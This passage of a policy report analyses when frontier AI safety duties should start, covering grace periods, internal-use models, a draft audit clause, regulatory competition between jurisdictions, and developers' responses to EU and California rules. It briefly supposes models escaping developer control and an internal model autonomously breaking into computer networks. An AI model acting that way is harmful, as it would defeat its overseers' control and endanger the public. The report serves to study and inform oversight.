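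The final stage relies heavily on judgement. No past record could show whether a company's true monthly risk was 1% or 2%, yet under a 1% limit that difference would decide whether the company could continue. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies would press assessors for favourable estimates. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, their combined chance of causing a catastrophe would reach about 40% after seventeen months. The group uses 40% as an example of the risk level the United States might achieve on its own, compared with 75% at full speed.

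The members disagree about whether to impose aggressive limits now or wait until Automated Coder is close. They all support moderate trials now, partly so that the government can learn how to enforce the rules. A legislature could adopt the trials without accepting the group's forecasts, because auditors who can check how a company uses its computing power would be useful for other duties too.

### Old models, updates and internal use

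The Omnibus exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, unless the provider later significantly changes the design. A company that has sold one unit of a system by then can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

For frontier models already on the market, a short, fixed grace period is better than a permanent exemption. A permanent exemption may work for a machine with a stable design, but a frontier model is usually an online service that its developer keeps changing. The exemption would give developers a reason to rush out a release before the cut-off and then make only small updates. The Omnibus gives providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content. The Commission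 had proposed six months, and legislators cut that to four.

For frontier models, the grace period should cover only work that is hard to do retroactively, such as reconstructing records of a model's training. Six months would usually be enough. Frameworks and incident reports should cover older models from the first day, as they do in the American state laws.

A test for substantial modification should compare a model with the last version the developer fully assessed. Suppose a developer must file a new report when a model's score on a set of dangerous tasks rises by 10%, and it makes four updates in a year, each raising the score by 4%. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, it never has to file a new report, even though the score has risen by 17% in total. Changes such as releasing a model's weights, removing a safeguard or letting the model act on outside computer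 systems should count as substantial whatever the score.

A duty tied to public release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. If a developer uses a new model for its own research for eight months before releasing it, a pre-release report arrives eight months after employees began relying on the model. ARI argues that internal models can reach dangerous capabilities before anything comparable is available to the public, so it counts internal use as deployment.

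The best starting point for a risk assessment is when the developer first uses the model internally for anything other than testing, or releases it outside the company if that comes first. Tests must be exempt because the developer has to run the model to assess it. Some duties should start earlier. Thieves can steal a model before anyone has used it, so security measures need to be in place before training ends. The EU already ties its notification duty to training.

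Regulators also need to know how developers use their internal models. Under ARI's plan, developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work. They would also report any material change within four business days. The reports would be confidential, with public summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight. This should weaken the objection that reporting on internal models would reveal research plans to competitors.

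### A draft clause

The following clause starts the clock for an audit duty when a threshold is met and allows a limited extension if standards or auditors are not ready in time. A dangerous capability can bring the audit forward.

1. A developer must have an independent audit under way within 180 days of starting training that will take a model past 10^26 operations in total, or within 180 days of this law taking effect, whichever is later. The auditor must report within a further six months.
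2. The agency may extend the 180 days once, by up to six months. It must first publish what is missing, who has to supply it, the new date, and what developers must do in the meantime.
3. No extension may run past 1 January 2028. If there is still no auditing standard, the auditor must check the developer against its own safety framework and publish the methods used.
4. If the developer, its auditor or the agency finds that a model has a capability the framework lists as dangerous, the developer must notify the agency within 72 hours and an audit must begin within 30 days. This applies to older models and to models used only inside the company, and it overrides any extension.
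5. The agency may not extend the dates for frameworks, incident reports or whistleblower protection.

If the law took effect on 1 January 2027, audits of existing frontier developers would have to begin by 30 June 2027, or by 30 December with the full extension. A newcomer that began its training run on 1 September 2027 would have until 28 February 2028. It could not get an extension because its ordinary deadline would fall after the long-stop date.

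Suppose a standards body promises an auditing standard for spring 2027 but finishes it in mid-2028. In June 2027 the agency publishes its reasons, extends the deadline to 30 December, and tells developers to keep the records an auditor will need in the meantime. Audits then begin without the standard. The first reports are hard to compare, and some are probably poor, but the delay is six months instead of the Omnibus's sixteen and affects only audits. The agency cannot extend the deadline again. The legislature still could, because no clause can bind a later legislature, but it would have to amend the law in public.

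Suppose that in August 2027, during the extension, a developer discovers that a model it uses only for research can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The developer's framework lists that capability as dangerous. A rule tied to public release would not apply, but under the draft clause the agency would hear about the discovery within three days and an audit would begin within 30.

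This works only if the developer set a reasonable danger level and tested the model honestly. The agency's own findings also count, but it may never have seen the model before the first audit. An audit also does not stop anyone from using a dangerous model. To do that, the law would need something like the emergency order in ARI's plan, which would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The clause also would not apply to a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the agency would need the power to lower that threshold.

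## When would a slower schedule in one place weaken rules elsewhere?

A legislature may choose a sensible start date and then abandon it because it fears that developers will move somewhere with a later one. Lawyers and economists have argued for fifty years about when such fears lead governments to weaken their rules. The answer depends largely on whether a firm can escape a rule by moving, and on who is harmed if it does.

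### The argument over Delaware

In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of writing company law for managers at the expense of shareholders. The state relied on fees from companies that incorporated there, and managers largely decided where to incorporate. Cary wanted Congress to set federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that states race to the top. He argued that investors would pay less for shares in a company under bad law, so managers who need to raise money have a reason to choose good law, and states have a reason to supply it.

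In *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, Kahan (2023) rejects the extreme versions of both the race-to-the-bottom and the race-to-the-top arguments. If states had raced all the way to the bottom, managers would have taken all of the shareholders' wealth, and they have not. Firms would always choose the law that makes them most valuable only if managers had no power over the choice or wanted exactly what shareholders want. The moderate versions are so similar that they are hard to distinguish empirically. For instance, leading scholars on both sides agree that managers regularly choose rules that protect them from hostile takeovers even though those rules make the firm less valuable.

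A firm can easily change which company law governs it, because it can reincorporate elsewhere without relocating staff or buildings. Kahan cites a count of 607 such moves between 1995 and 2013. But shareholders must approve the move, and founders who choose a bad law before selling shares to the public will get a lower price for them. The people an AI catastrophe could harm lack these protections, because they don't vote on where a developer trains its models and most of them own no shares in it. Customers and insurers may put some pressure on developers, but the main argument for a race to the top applies poorly to catastrophic risk.

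### When competition does little harm

*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models local governments that want to attract industry because more capital raises local wages. Each government sets a tax or subsidy on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. If the workers in a jurisdiction are all alike, majority voting produces the socially best result, and the government does not tax capital. The voters who would earn more under a weaker standard would also have to live with the pollution.

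Suppose a weaker standard would raise wages in a town by $10 million and cause $12 million in pollution damage. If all the damage stays in the town, voters will reject the change. If $8 million of the damage falls on neighbouring towns, they will accept the change, because their own town bears only $4 million. Weak security for AI models resembles the second case, since a thief can use a stolen model against people anywhere.

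The result also depends on the assumption that capital is not taxed. A government that taxes capital earns revenue from each new factory, which gives it a reason to relax the standard further than its voters would otherwise want. A leading AI developer may bring its host tax revenue, highly paid jobs and a military advantage, so governments may compete harder for it than for an ordinary factory.

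Richard Revesz, a law professor, used models of this kind in 1992 to argue against the race-to-the-bottom case for federal environmental rules. He argued that states compete for industry much as firms compete for customers, and that nobody had shown why competition between states should turn out worse. He added that if Congress fixed environmental standards, states could compete in other ways, such as lower taxes or weaker workplace safety rules. Likewise, governments that agreed on a common start date for AI audits could still offer developers cheap electricity or lax enforcement.

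Revesz accepted that pollution crossing state borders could justify federal rules. His argument therefore applies poorly to catastrophic AI risk, because much of the harm could fall outside the jurisdiction that set the rule. It applies better to duties with mostly local effects, such as whistleblower protection for a company's own employees.

### When strict rules spread

Competition can also make rules stricter. In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described a California effect, named after the state's emission standards for cars. Carmakers had to meet those standards to sell in California, wherever they built the cars. Once a manufacturer has paid to meet a strict standard, it has less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere, and may want it so that competitors have to pay too.

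Anu Bradford, another law professor, later set out the conditions for the Brussels effect, her term for the EU's practical ability to regulate the world alone. The EU's market must be large enough that firms would rather comply than leave. Regulators need the expertise and powers to enforce their rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must target something that cannot easily move, such as sales to consumers. Firms must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to operate differently in each market.

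This last condition holds for some frontier AI duties but not others. A developer cannot easily secure a model's weights for European users alone, so an early security duty in a large market tends to protect people outside it too. But the developer can send incident reports only to New York. An early start date should therefore have the widest effect when the duty concerns the whole company or the model itself.

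### Two games

Suppose governments A and B each choose whether to start a safety duty early or late. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

Under location rules, each duty binds only developers inside the jurisdiction. A government that starts early loses 4 points, say through administration and slower development, and each side gains 3 points in safety. If both start early, each gains 3 points from its own rule and 3 from the other's, for a net gain of 2 after the loss of 4.

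| Location rules | B starts early | B starts late |
|---|---|---|
| A starts early | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A starts late | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A gets 1 more by waiting, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both wait and get nothing, although each would prefer that both start early. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Even if no developer moves, each government waits because it bears the whole cost of its rule and receives only half the benefit. This is free-riding, not yet a race for business. Competition for business can produce exactly the same payoffs without any harm crossing a border. Suppose starting early still costs 4 and brings 6 in safety, all of it at home, but business worth 3 moves to the other side if only one government starts early. The government that starts early gets 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, and the other gets 3. A rule that developers could not escape by moving would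 solve the problem in this case, but not in the free-riding case.

If the duty is instead a market-access rule that reaches every developer, one government acting early gives each side a safety benefit of 6 and bears a burden of 4 itself. The second government's rule adds nothing, because every developer already has to comply with the first.

| Market-access rules | B starts early | B starts late |
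|---|---|---|
| A starts early | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| A starts late | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each government would rather the other started early, since waiting then brings 6 instead of 2. But if the other is certain to wait, starting early brings 2 and waiting brings nothing, so one of them should start early. In this case, the slower government benefits from its neighbour's work without weakening the neighbour's earlier schedule.

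Even so, both governments could end up waiting in the second game. If they had to choose at the same moment without talking, each might gamble that the other would start early. Starting early brings 2 for certain, and waiting brings, on average, 6 times the probability that the other government starts early, so the two choices are equally good when that probability is one in three. If each government started early with that probability, both would wait 44% of the time. Legislatures usually act in public and at different times, which makes this outcome less likely, but a government might still stall for years in the hope that another will go first.

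The second game also assumes that every developer sells in the early mover's market. An American rule of this kind would bind a Chinese developer with American users, but not one that served only China. The same rule could therefore put the United States in the second game with the EU and in something closer to the first game with China.

### Why a later date is tempting

A firm may keep an advantage it gained during a delay long after the delay ends. Delays still look like small concessions because they expire on their own, while a weak standard lasts until someone strengthens it.

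Suppose that under location rules, government A postpones a duty by twelve months and attracts a research campus that would otherwise have gone to B. The campus brings A 0.05 a month for ten years, or 6 in total. Without the duty, A's own residents bear 0.1 a month in expected harm, or 1.2 over the year, so A gains 4.8 overall. If A had dropped the duty for all ten years for the same campus, the harm would have been 12 and A would have lost 6. A government might therefore delay a rule that it would never agree to weaken permanently. If B postpones too, the campus has no reason to choose A, and each side loses 1.2 without gaining anything from the delay.

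If a duty starts a year later in A than in B, a company planning a data centre campus that will run for ten years would face the duty for nine years in A and ten in B, so the difference would rarely decide where to build. A training run that takes a few months is easier to move, because a developer could finish it in A before the duty starts and keep the model afterwards. If the law also exempts legacy models, the temporary gap gives that model a permanent advantage. A developer may also expect a government that has postponed a duty once to postpone it again, as financial regulators did with the margin rules for derivatives.

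Governments can compete over when a duty starts mostly between the law's adoption and the start date, because postponing the duty saves developers much less once they have hired staff and set up procedures. A long lead time therefore gives other governments more time to react. If one government delays a duty by three months and another needs nine months to amend its law, the delay will end before the second government can match it. A two-year delay would give the second government plenty of time to follow.

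### What a race requires

For a slower schedule in one place to set off a race to the bottom, four conditions must hold:

1. Developers can move the activity that the duty covers, or expand it elsewhere.
2. The duty does not follow them.
3. Part of the harm from delay falls on other places, or the business brings its host unusually large benefits.
4. Governments change their dates in response to one another.

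If the activity cannot move, a government gains no business by delaying. If the duty applies to a developer in every large market, wherever the developer is based, moving does not help it. If the harm stays mostly local, as in Oates and Schwab's model, a government that delays mostly hurts its own voters. If governments set their dates independently, the dates may differ for years without causing a race to the bottom.

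A legislature has the most control over the second condition, because it can attach a duty to the sale of an AI model rather than to where the model is trained. The first and fourth depend on how firms and governments actually behave, which no theoretical model can establish.

A threat to move can delay safety duties even if no developer would carry it out. A government that wrongly believes a data centre will leave may postpone a duty, and its neighbour may then postpone its own in response. Both duties would start later even though the first condition was false.

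### Do safety rules push AI development abroad?

People who believe that strict rules put a country at a disadvantage in AI usually make three points: compliance takes money and staff away from building models, regulatory review delays releases, and researchers and investors move to countries with fewer requirements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) attributes versions of this argument to several companies and politicians. According to Abiri, OpenAI warned the US government that regulatory arbitrage would drive development to jurisdictions with little oversight.

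Some warnings about relocation concern problems that a slower safety schedule would not fix. For example, in a passage Abiri quotes, Anthropic told the US government that developers might have to move overseas if the country failed to meet their energy needs.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a policy in which a country gives up oversight now to win the AI race and plans to restore it later. The policy makes sense only if the speed gained produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers substantially, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer despite the risks of getting there without safeguards. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, and the first two are most directly relevant to start dates.

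Leads in AI seem to have been short-lived. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over roughly the same period. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Abiri attributes this to rapid improvements in efficiency, many developers releasing their models openly, and researchers moving between companies and countries.

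These figures end in early 2025 and probably overstate the convergence. When both countries' models approach the maximum score on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one model is still much better at harder tasks. Rapid diffusion means that a country gains little by postponing a duty for the sake of a lead. It also means that a dangerous capability one country holds back may soon appear elsewhere, so national rules alone can delay its spread only for a limited time.

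The evidence on how much regulation slows firms is mixed. Abiri cites Bradford's argument that Europe's technology sector lags mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. Some regulators have also made their own procedures faster. The UK's financial regulator let firms test products under supervision and cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These cases show that better procedures can shorten delays, but a 9.9-month review is still much slower than no review. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules are costly, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

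Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had to hold back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months while regulators finished a mandatory security assessment. Abiri rightly uses the case to show that Chinese developers do not race without constraints, but it also supports the other side of the argument, because it shows that requiring approval before release can delay a release by half a year. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require approval, so they should slow developers much less. A government worried about losing developers therefore has far more reason to examine the start date of a licensing system than the start date of incident reporting.

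A market-access rule largely removes a developer's reason to move abroad, but it can still slow that developer compared with one that never sells in the market.

### When developers are racing too

Developers compete even when every government follows the same schedule. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

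Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

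Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With *µ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

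Governments can make this race worse by raising enmity, for example by persuading developers that a foreign rival's success would be a national catastrophe. In the model, teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows who is ahead, so a public report that reveals a developer's exact capabilities might also intensify the race. This is a reason to let developers send some details to the regulator in confidence, but not a good reason to postpone reporting, because the model leaves out everything a regulator or the public could do with the information.

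Armstrong and colleagues' model has no safety rule, but one can be added. If two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 know neither their own capability nor the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one government then requires full safety from its team and the other requires nothing, the unregulated team wins more often, so it has less need to take risks. Its best safety level rises to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%. The regulated team's chance of winning drops from a half to a third. In this simple case, a rule that starts early on one side makes both sides safer, but the government that adopts it has to accept that its developer will probably lose.

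In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals do too, but by much less. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on research that makes models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three, but a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on this research and finish the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint value would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they spend on this research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%.

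The labs race because each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates and each hopes to take the prize from the others. In the main version, most of the pressure comes from the prize, but this result depends partly on Gan's choice to set the strength of the contest so that labs would spend 50% on research. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the prize accounts for less than half of the extra risk from racing, on average, and the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

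The model gives a rough idea of how much an early start date might disadvantage the government that sets it. If a safety duty set one lab back by a month but not its two rivals, that lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 32%. A six-month setback, like the one Baidu suffered, would cut it to 24%. Gan models labs, not governments, but a government that wants its own developer to win would care about the same odds. It should have little reason to postpone a reporting duty that takes a few weeks of staff time, and much more reason to postpone an approval process that its rivals don't have.

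A common start date would remove that disadvantage but wouldn't end the race between developers. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 and that sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if the accord's audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also race faster, with 75% going to capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited the labs' speed. Frameworks and audits under the state laws also let developers choose how fast they go.

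More competitors also raise the danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Armstrong and colleagues also find that more teams usually mean more risk, although the opposite can happen when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. A government that postpones a safety duty to help a domestic start-up catch up may therefore increase the danger both by leaving developers without the duty for longer and by adding a competitor to the race.

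## How do developers respond when timetables differ?

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, revised its safety framework two days before California's duties began, and replaced it about a month before the European Commission could start to fine model providers. In the first revision, dated 30 December, xAI (2025) stated that it complied with California's act. In a version effective from 30 June, xAI (2026) adopted the terms and list of risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company neither moved nor left either market.

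When start dates differ, developers can do several things besides complying. They can hold a product back from one market, release it before a cut-off, relocate, keep a model for internal use, or lobby for a later date. Governments have more reason to fear an early start date if developers often relocate or withhold products than if they mostly comply.

### One document for several laws

The EU's code of practice sets out how a provider can meet its duties under the AI Act. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) lists the code's three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline do not get the legal certainty that signatories do.

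Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the code, joining Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to PPC Land (2025). A day later xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties.

Refusing to sign the code did not give Meta a later start date. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) explain that a company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission expects such a company to explain how its measures meet the act, for example by comparing them with the code's, and warns that it may ask for more information and more access to models.

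| Developer | Chapters of the EU code | Main public framework | One document for California and the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes, alongside a voluntary policy |
| Anthropic | All | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Probably, alongside a voluntary policy |
| Google | All | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Apparently, with no separate voluntary policy |
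| xAI | Safety and security only | Frontier AI Framework, December 2025 and June 2026 | One document, rewritten between the two deadlines |
| Meta | None | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Written before either law's duties applied |

The clearest case is OpenAI, whose *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its California framework and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. The document uses "systemic risk" to cover the risks that either law regulates, so it includes California's threshold for catastrophic harm as well as harmful manipulation, which is on the EU's list but not California's. OpenAI OpCo, an American company, is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland is responsible for the EU code. OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May, nearly five months after California's framework duty began and about two months before EU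 fines became possible.

Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail its plans. Anthropic says the framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its December description of the framework did not mention harmful manipulation, but by July 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed it among the risks covered. The addition suggests that the framework now also serves the EU code, though Anthropic's description does not say so.

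Google seems to use its ordinary safety policy for compliance as well. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a researcher at the institute GovAI, finds no sign of a separate compliance framework and welcomes this, arguing that a separate document wasn't necessary for Anthropic or OpenAI either.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework is harder to fit to either law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the framework's only subjects as cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. California's law also covers models that escape their developer's control, so Meta would have needed to extend or supplement the framework by January 2026.

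### Is it the strictest rule that spreads?

No single law is the strictest in every respect. The EU code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is shorter than any of these, so a developer that wanted a single reporting procedure for every jurisdiction would have to combine deadlines from several laws.

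Testing is easier to share, because users in California and Japan also benefit when a company tests a model properly for the EU. The code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or safer. Kodama and Chen note that the code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release. Whistleblower protection does not carry over to other places, because the special protections in SB 53 cover only employees based in California.

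But a shared document may also follow the weaker rule. The EU code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It also says it "may" seek help from independent evaluators. The public document is a summary of OpenAI's EU framework, and the full version may commit the company to more.

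Enforcement dates seem to have affected when developers acted. Signatories have been expected to follow the code since August 2025, and Google's framework covered harmful manipulation by that September. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published frameworks that covered it, or added it to existing ones, between late December 2025 and July 2026, as the date for fines approached. They may have given the Commission confidential versions earlier, so this is only weak evidence that they waited.

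The laws are also only partly responsible for these frameworks. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four joined later. METR counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025, before any American state law required one. None of the twelve was Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba were absent, as was Z.ai, which had made the Seoul promise under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. For companies that already have a policy, an early law adds a penalty for breaking their own published framework.

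That penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary policy for practices that go beyond legal requirements and a separate document for regulators. A company can then set an ambitious goal without risking a fine for missing it. This is sensible if it lets companies experiment, but it also keeps the voluntary promises easy to withdraw.

A later schedule abroad could weaken a developer's safeguards at home even if no government changed its law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already public, Google considers the extra risk from its own release likely to be low. A rival that released such a model under a later schedule could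 therefore make it easier for Google to justify weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for each release taken alone, but if every developer follows it, the safeguards of the least careful developer become the standard for the others.

### Products withheld from Europe

Holding a product back from one market lets a company avoid a rule there, or gain time to comply, without giving up its other markets. The incentive is strongest when the rule requires approval or a redesign and the market is small. Several companies have launched AI products late in the EU or excluded it, but the best-known cases involved privacy or competition law.

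| Product | What happened in the EU | Company's explanation | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched 13 July 2023, nearly four months after the US and UK | Needed to answer the Irish privacy regulator's questions | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Meta AI assistant | Paused June 2024, launched March 2025 | Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on users' posts | GDPR |
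| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld from July 2024; Llama 4's licence excluded EU companies and residents in April 2025 | "Unpredictable" European regulation | Mainly GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Launched March 2025, five months after the US | Rules on working with rivals' products could weaken privacy and security | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | Launched December 2025, three months after the US | Needed more engineering to meet the same rules | Digital Markets Act |

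The companies themselves gave the explanations in the table, and they have an interest in blaming a law for a delay that may also have commercial or technical causes. The Bard and Meta AI delays are better documented than the others because Ireland's privacy regulator publicly confirmed its part in them.

None of these companies blamed the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. This is partly because four of the five cases began before those duties applied in August 2025. The duties also place fewer demands on a product. Apple had to change how its features worked with other companies' devices, and Meta had to settle whether it could train on Europeans' posts. A developer that has already written a safety framework for California can send much the same document to EU regulators.

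Meta's Llama licence shows the limits of withholding a model from the EU. Meta publishes the weights for anyone to download, so it can forbid a company in Paris to use them but cannot easily stop it. A copy downloaded elsewhere could also cause harm in the EU. Withholding a chatbot is more effective because the developer controls the service, but someone outside the EU can still use it to carry out a cyberattack that harms people there.

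Delaying a product for a few months mostly affects users, and the developer's jobs and data centres stay where they are, so a government loses less than it would if the developer left. Repeated delays could still persuade voters that a rule was too burdensome, particularly if the product is popular and the company blames the rule.

### Releases before a cut-off

If a law exempts products already on the market, a company or its customers can gain by acting early. The best evidence comes from trucks. From January 2007, American rules required new heavy diesel engines to emit about 90% less soot. The new engines cost more, and truck operators were unsure whether they would be reliable. Anyone who bought a truck with an older engine could keep driving it.

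In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (2018), Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins found that sales rose sharply in the months before the standard took effect and fell by a similar amount in the months after. This suggests that buyers mostly brought forward purchases they would have made anyway. Industry figures show that Americans bought about 284,000 of the heaviest class of truck in 2006 and 151,000 in 2007, though a weaker economy explains some of that drop.

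The EU's AI Act created a similar incentive, because providers of models released before 2 August 2025 had two extra years to comply. The table lists the main language models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI first released to the public in the four months before and the four months after that date. It leaves out small and specialised versions.

| 2 April to 1 August 2025 | 2 August to 1 December 2025 |
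|---|---|
| Llama 4 (5 April) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August) |
| GPT-4.1 (14 April) | GPT-5 (7 August) |
| o3 (16 April) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) |
| Claude 4 (22 May) | GPT-5.1 (12 November) |
| Grok 4 (9 July) | Grok 4.1 (17 November) |
| | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) |

Five of the twelve releases came before the cut-off and seven after, so there is no sign of a rush. But with so few releases, only a very large rush would be detectable. If each release were equally likely to fall on either side, nine or more would come before the cut-off about 7% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a researcher would therefore need at least ten early releases to treat the result as more than chance. The result also depends on which releases count as new models.

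Even ten early releases would not establish a motive, because developers also time releases to respond to competitors, attract investors or use new chips as they become available. Internal plans showing that a company brought a launch forward because of the AI Act would be much better evidence.

GPT-5's release is more informative than the totals. OpenAI launched the flagship model five days after the cut-off, although an earlier launch might have given it two more years to comply. Either the model was not ready or the extra time mattered little to OpenAI. The time may have mattered little because OpenAI had agreed to follow the code from August 2025 anyway, and because California's framework duty would soon cover its older models.

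A developer may also get some of the benefit without rushing. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a provider's later work on its own model as part of that model, so an update released after the cut-off might share the older model's deadline. Claude Opus 4.1 came out three days after the cut-off but might have qualified for the earlier model's deadline as a version of Claude Opus 4, so its release date alone doesn't show which deadline applied.

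Truck buyers also had more to gain than AI developers do. A truck with an old engine can run for well over a decade, while a frontier model soon loses customers to a better one. If a developer can sell a model for eighteen months before it becomes obsolete, two years of extra time would cover the model's whole commercial life. But rushing the launch by three months to get that time might mean releasing a weaker product into a competitive market. The early release would be worthwhile only if it avoided a substantial cost, and publishing a framework that already exists costs little.

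### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company instead set up a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, whose board now oversees systemic risk for the EU under the shared framework.

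In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made a similar warning about California's SB 1047, writing that the safety bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Newsom vetoed it the following month, so Kwon's prediction was never tested. Newsom signed the milder SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI stayed in California.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort in a dispute over the company's plan to restructure, which state officials could challenge under charity law. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. California's attorney general later announced that the company had committed to staying in the state as part of an agreement over the restructuring. The possibility of moving became a bargaining point in this case, although the dispute was not about safety duties.

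There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape an AI safety duty. Companies do sometimes move for political reasons, though. In July 2024, Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, citing a California law governing what schools may tell parents about a child's gender identity.

That is roughly what one would expect from market-access rules, because a developer could not escape them by moving from San Francisco to Austin. A developer that moved would also have to persuade its researchers to come along or leave them for competitors to hire.

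The record is much less informative about rules based on where training takes place, because developers could train in data centres elsewhere without moving their headquarters or announcing anything. Developers already choose sites for cheap electricity and available land, so a government would find it hard to tell whether a safety rule had changed their choice.

### Models kept inside the company

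A developer can delay duties tied to a model's release by postponing the release. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company said it did not plan to release a model with that ability for many months. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected partners doing defensive security work and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

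Neither case appears to be an attempt to avoid a legal deadline. OpenAI described its model as experimental research, and Anthropic set up its programme to help defenders find and fix software flaws. But both cases show that a very capable model can exist, and be useful to some people, well before the public can buy it.

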